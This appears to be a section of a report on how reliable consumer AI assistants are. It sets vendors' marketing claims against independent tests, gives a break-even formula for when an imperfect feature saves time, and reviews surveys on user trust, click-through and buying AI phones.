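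Announcing some features early can be reasonable. App developers need to know in advance so they can write the functions that Siri uses, and people who keep a phone for years benefit from knowing what it may do later. NAD's rules allow companies to advertise a future product if they can support the claim and make clear that the product is not yet available. NAD did not object to Apple's description of the new Siri once the bold notice was in place.

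Releasing a feature early reveals failures that appear only in people's homes, and these failed requests help engineers decide what to fix. People who like trying new things also get useful functions sooner.

This argument works best when people have chosen to test something, can go back to the old version and haven't paid extra because of the new one. Kevin Roose, for example, could return to the old Alexa. The iPhone buyers, by contrast, had already bought the phone and had no new Siri to test. Apple held back software that it considered too unreliable, as critics of early releases ask companies to do, but it made the mistake of advertising the software before knowing when it would be ready.

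### Claims and measurements

Some of the claims below have a close independent measurement. Others have only a company's own figures, or none at all.

| Company and claim | Best measurement available |
|---|---|
| Apple: Apple Intelligence is "Available Now" (2024) | Release dates: the features that the National Advertising Division examined arrived in December 2024 and March 2025, and the new Siri in September 2026 |
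| Apple: Siri uses personal information and acts across apps | **No published success rate.** David Pogue's 125 tests had "a few failures" |
| Apple: notification summaries improved in iOS 26 | **None** |
| Amazon: "50+ things to try with Alexa+" | About half of Pogue's 135 tasks succeeded, many of them from this list |
| Google: a 2026 update cut Gemini for Home's delay by roughly 30% to 40% | **No independent measurement.** The figures are Google's own |
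| Google: Gemini responds to voice and video as in the 2023 demonstration | **None from the NAD case**, which closed without a ruling |
| Google: AI Overviews are backed up by top web results | Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of claims on trending searches |
| Microsoft: Copilot makes users more productive | **No measured gain in the study behind the claim.** Between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive |
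| Workado: its AI detector is 98% accurate | 53% on general-purpose content, according to the FTC |

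## When an imperfect feature is worth using, and what users say

A feature can work less well than advertised and still be worth using. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it succeeds, how much time a success saves, how long the result takes to check and how serious a failure is.

### The break-even success rate

Let p be the success rate, s the time saved by a success, v the time spent checking each result and c the extra time lost to a failure. On average, the feature saves time when

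p × s > v + (1 − p) × c

The left side is the average time saved per attempt, and the right side is the time spent on checking and failures. Solving for p gives a break-even point of (v + c) / (s + c), above which the feature saves time overall.

Suppose a successful request saves 30 seconds, checking any result takes 10, and fixing a failure takes 120. The break-even success rate is then 130/150, or about 87%. At an 80% success rate, the user loses an average of 10 seconds per attempt, and at 95% the user gains 12.5. If the assistant takes ten seconds longer to respond, a success saves only 20 seconds, and the break-even rate rises to about 93%.

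The times in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on the task.

| Task | Saved by a success | Checking | Cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 87% |
| Reminder, unchecked | 30 seconds | none | 1 hour | 99.2% |
| Reminder, with a glance at the screen | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 20 seconds | 46% |
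| Draft of an email | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 19% |

People forgive a clumsy draft because they can see the problem and delete the draft in less than a minute. In this example, the feature is worth using even if four out of five drafts are useless. A missed alarm, however, causes harm before anyone notices it.

Glancing at the screen makes such a difference because users can catch a failure while it is still quick to fix. At a 95% success rate, they lose about two and a half minutes per attempt on average if they don't check the reminder, and save about 25 seconds if they do. The screen has to show the stored reminder, though, not just a confirmation written by the language model.

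Checking can also take so long that no success rate is high enough. If reading the pages behind a written search answer takes as long as an ordinary search, v equals s and the threshold is 100%, so the answer saves time only for people who don't check it.

The formula covers only time, and s varies from person to person. For someone who finds typing difficult, a dictated message might save five minutes instead of 30 seconds. With the other figures from the first row, that person's break-even rate is 31%, so they could find a feature well worth having even if it annoys most owners.

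### Giving up too early and trusting too much

The formula requires the success rate, which people can usually only guess. Vendors rarely publish one, and learning it from personal experience is slow. An owner would need to see about 360 reminders in a row go off correctly to be 95% confident that they work more than 99.2% of the time. At ten reminders a day, that would take more than five weeks.

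Many people decide much sooner. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms do better than the human alternative. People who applied that standard would abandon almost any assistant. With 70 requests a week and a 95% success rate, the chance of a week without a failure is about 3%. At a 99% success rate, it is about 50%.

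People who give up also miss later improvements. Daniel Wroclawski saw Alexa+ improve within weeks, but he had a reason to try again because he was reviewing it. Giving up may still be right at the time, because below the break-even rate further attempts lose time on average. Users can easily check whether a feature has improved by trying it after an update on something unimportant, such as a reminder to water a plant.

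Trusting a feature too much is harder to correct, because the user may never see the errors. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the user notices one in five of those errors, the chatbot will seem right 98% of the time. Fluent writing makes the errors harder to notice. A researcher quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

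Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce over-reliance on a model's answers, according to research by Kim and colleagues cited in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025). As with confidence ratings, these phrases help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

### Trusted answers and unopened links

The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, surveys how people treat AI answers in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the UK and the US. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the results. Among people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But when people gave their reasons for using AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said the information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere.

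These answers are compatible, because someone can trust a chatbot enough for everyday questions without thinking it better than other sources. Many everyday questions, such as an actor's age, have a low c because a wrong answer does little harm.

Chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of users trusted it, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public overall. People may come to trust chatbots by using them, or those who distrust them may avoid them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would show that the trust is deserved.

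Among Reuters Institute respondents who used chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*. Several headlines have reported that hardly anyone follows the links. The Reuters Institute did find that only 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines, but the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Those who did were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news. However, they are unusually keen followers of news, and people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have.

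One study suggests that ordinary users check less. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose money when readers don't click. Reeves reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

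The headline on that article calls unreliable answers "good enough" for most users. Reeves gives no figure for how many people think so. He infers it from whether they click after reading an answer, but people who don't click may be careless, may have asked about something unimportant, or may have known roughly what the answer should be. The pattern among frequent users is more worrying. About a quarter of monthly AI Mode users stopped at the answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves attributes this to complacency, but it could also be that easily satisfied people become daily users, since the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone over time.

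Many people seem to rely on the name of the source instead of checking an AI's answer. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that more than 90% of people trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited publisher, compared with about 10% when they completely distrusted it. This shortcut is unreliable because models often misreport their sources, and a respected name makes those errors more convincing.

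### Unreliability as a complaint

Anthropic's study is by far the largest collection of users' worries about AI. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, and Claude sorted their answers into categories. The most common concern was unreliability, raised by 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People named 2.3 concerns on average, so these figures show how many people mentioned each concern, not how many considered it the most important. Worry about jobs predicted how people felt about AI overall better than worry about unreliability did.

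The question was also broader than the ranking suggests. Interviewers asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against what the person wanted or valued, so people could answer with thoughts about the future as easily as with complaints about a product. Another part of the analysis, closer to daily experience, found that 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had encountered it first-hand. Only 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Among the five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic compared, this was the only one in which the harm came up more often.

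For time, by contrast, participants mentioned the benefit more often than the problem. Half mentioned saving time, while 18% mentioned productivity gains that turned out to be illusory, for example because checking used up the time saved. One American called this a permanent "fact-check tax". The time spent checking is v in the formula, and it applies whether the answer is right or wrong.

Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report better decisions. An error in a contract is expensive, but so is an hour of a lawyer's reading, and lawyers are trained to check documents.

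Anthropic sells the kind of product it was asking about, and Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. The sample may matter more, because it consists of active users who had already found Claude worth keeping. People who gave up because of errors are mostly missing, so the true share of people put off by unreliability could be higher. Li and colleagues studied more than 50,000 Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots, posted up to June 2025, and reliability was again the most common problem. Reddit has the opposite bias, because people are more likely to post about a failure than about an answer that was fine.

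### Phone features and the decision to buy

Most surveys about AI on phones are commercial, and they don't distinguish between valuing AI features, using them and buying a phone for them. The technology site CNET surveyed more than 2,200 American adults in 2025. Only 11% said they would buy a new phone for its AI features, seven percentage points fewer than a year earlier, according to Voronoi. MacTech's *Survey says that AI features are a low priority* (2025) reports that price mattered to 62% and battery life to 54%. EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* reports that, in the same survey, 29% found the features unhelpful and didn't want more of them, and 3% would pay extra.

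A feature can be useful even if it doesn't sell phones. Most people would miss their phone's spelling checker, though few would choose a phone for it. Use is a better measure of usefulness, and 13% of phone owners relied on AI for writing or summarising text. These figures predate the new Siri by more than a year, so they reflect what Americans thought of the first generation of these features.

In India, by contrast, the market research firm CyberMedia Research found that 68% of consumers prioritised AI features when buying a phone and 57% understood and actively used them, according to IANS's *68 pc consumers prioritise AI features while buying smartphones* (2026). AI ranked above price and battery life. The year between the surveys may explain some of the difference, and Indian buyers may well be keener on AI. The wording probably matters too, because it is easier to agree that AI is a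 priority than to say it would make you replace your phone. The Indian survey also counted AI improvements to photos under camera quality, which 70% wanted.

Two other polls deserve less weight. In late 2024, SellCell, a site for selling used electronics, found that 73% of iPhone users and 87% of Samsung users thought AI added little or no value, according to TechNewsWorld's *Apple, Samsung Users Unimpressed by AI on Their Phones*. Apple had released its first AI features only weeks earlier, and SellCell has little reason to play down disappointment with new phones. In September 2026, Android Authority readers said they cared more about reliability and software that lasts for years than about new features (Mehta, 2026, *Surveys reveal what people want from new phones, and it's refreshingly boring*). Readers of a phone site are not typical owners, though they might be expected to like novelty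 more than most people do.

### Does the word "AI" help to sell a product?

Experiments can test this more directly than surveys because researchers can change only the product's description. Cicek and colleagues (2024) found that mentioning artificial intelligence in a product description lowered people's stated intention to buy. This is an average effect, so some people may have become more willing to buy.

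*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more willing to use AI. The pattern appeared across seven studies, which included a comparison of 27 countries and a survey of students. Most people guess the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

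People who knew less about AI were keener on it even though, on average, they considered it less capable and less ethical than knowledgeable people did, and feared it more. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. In their last study, some participants considered tasks that need no such qualities, and among them the more knowledgeable people were keener. Setting a timer is surely a task of this second kind, so the original pattern may apply more to chatbots that give advice than to kitchen speakers.

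Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI. This is uncomfortable because those customers may also be the least prepared for answers that are fluent but wrong.

The finding has held up only in part. Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed the one study in the set based on past use of real products, as reported by 401 people recruited online. He found the overall link again, but the original analysis had averaged five kinds of tool. When he separated them, the link was strong for image generators, design services, health apps and productivity tools. It was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and statistically significant with one set of control variables but not with another.

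For the other tools, the difference was mainly in whether people had ever tried them. The estimated chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% among people with very low knowledge to 82% among those with very high knowledge. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%. This was a reanalysis of existing data, not a replication, and it doesn't address the other six studies. Still, ChatGPT is the tool in that list most like the features on phones and speakers, and the evidence that less knowledgeable people use it more is weak.

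### What heavy use does and doesn't prove

Use of AI has grown quickly despite complaints about its faults. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries using tools such as ChatGPT every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Simon reports that it reached 51% in 2026. However, Nield (2026), in *Rise of the AI refuseniks*, reports a survey by the publisher Future in which heavy daily use fell sharply over the past year. Both can be true if more people use AI occasionally while some enthusiasts cut back.

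People have been slower to let AI act for them. Simon reports that 67% of respondents had not used an AI agent in the previous week, and only 14% had used one for a real task. This roughly fits the formula, since a wrong booking does more harm than a wrong sentence, but many people may not have come across an agent yet.

All these figures are self-reported, and data on measured behaviour is scarcer. The AOP study found that traffic sent to leading British publishers' sites fell by 7.1% on average in the first half of 2025, which is consistent with people reading the answer without clicking through. The drop doesn't show whether those answers were right.

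Heavy use is weak evidence of reliability. People don't always choose to use a feature. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine in the previous week, and many of them had presumably just typed a search. People also keep using features whose errors do little harm or go unnoticed. Failures can even increase measured use, since someone who asks three times before the light goes off has made three requests. The growing use of Alexa+ that Amazon cited in reply to David Pogue's test is therefore compatible with his poor results.

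Low use is equally ambiguous. ITC.ua's *AI is coming out of every crevice of a smartphone* cites a survey from before the new Siri, in which 61% of iPhone users used the assistant but only 10% of those used it daily. It also reports that 20% of users didn't know how to use the AI on their phones and that 41% avoided it because of privacy. A more reliable feature wouldn't win back either group.

Vendors can see from their own records how often people repeat a request within a minute, undo what the assistant did, or switch a feature off, and whether people who had a failure in the first week still use the feature in the tenth. These numbers would be far better evidence than the total number of requests, but companies seldom publish them.
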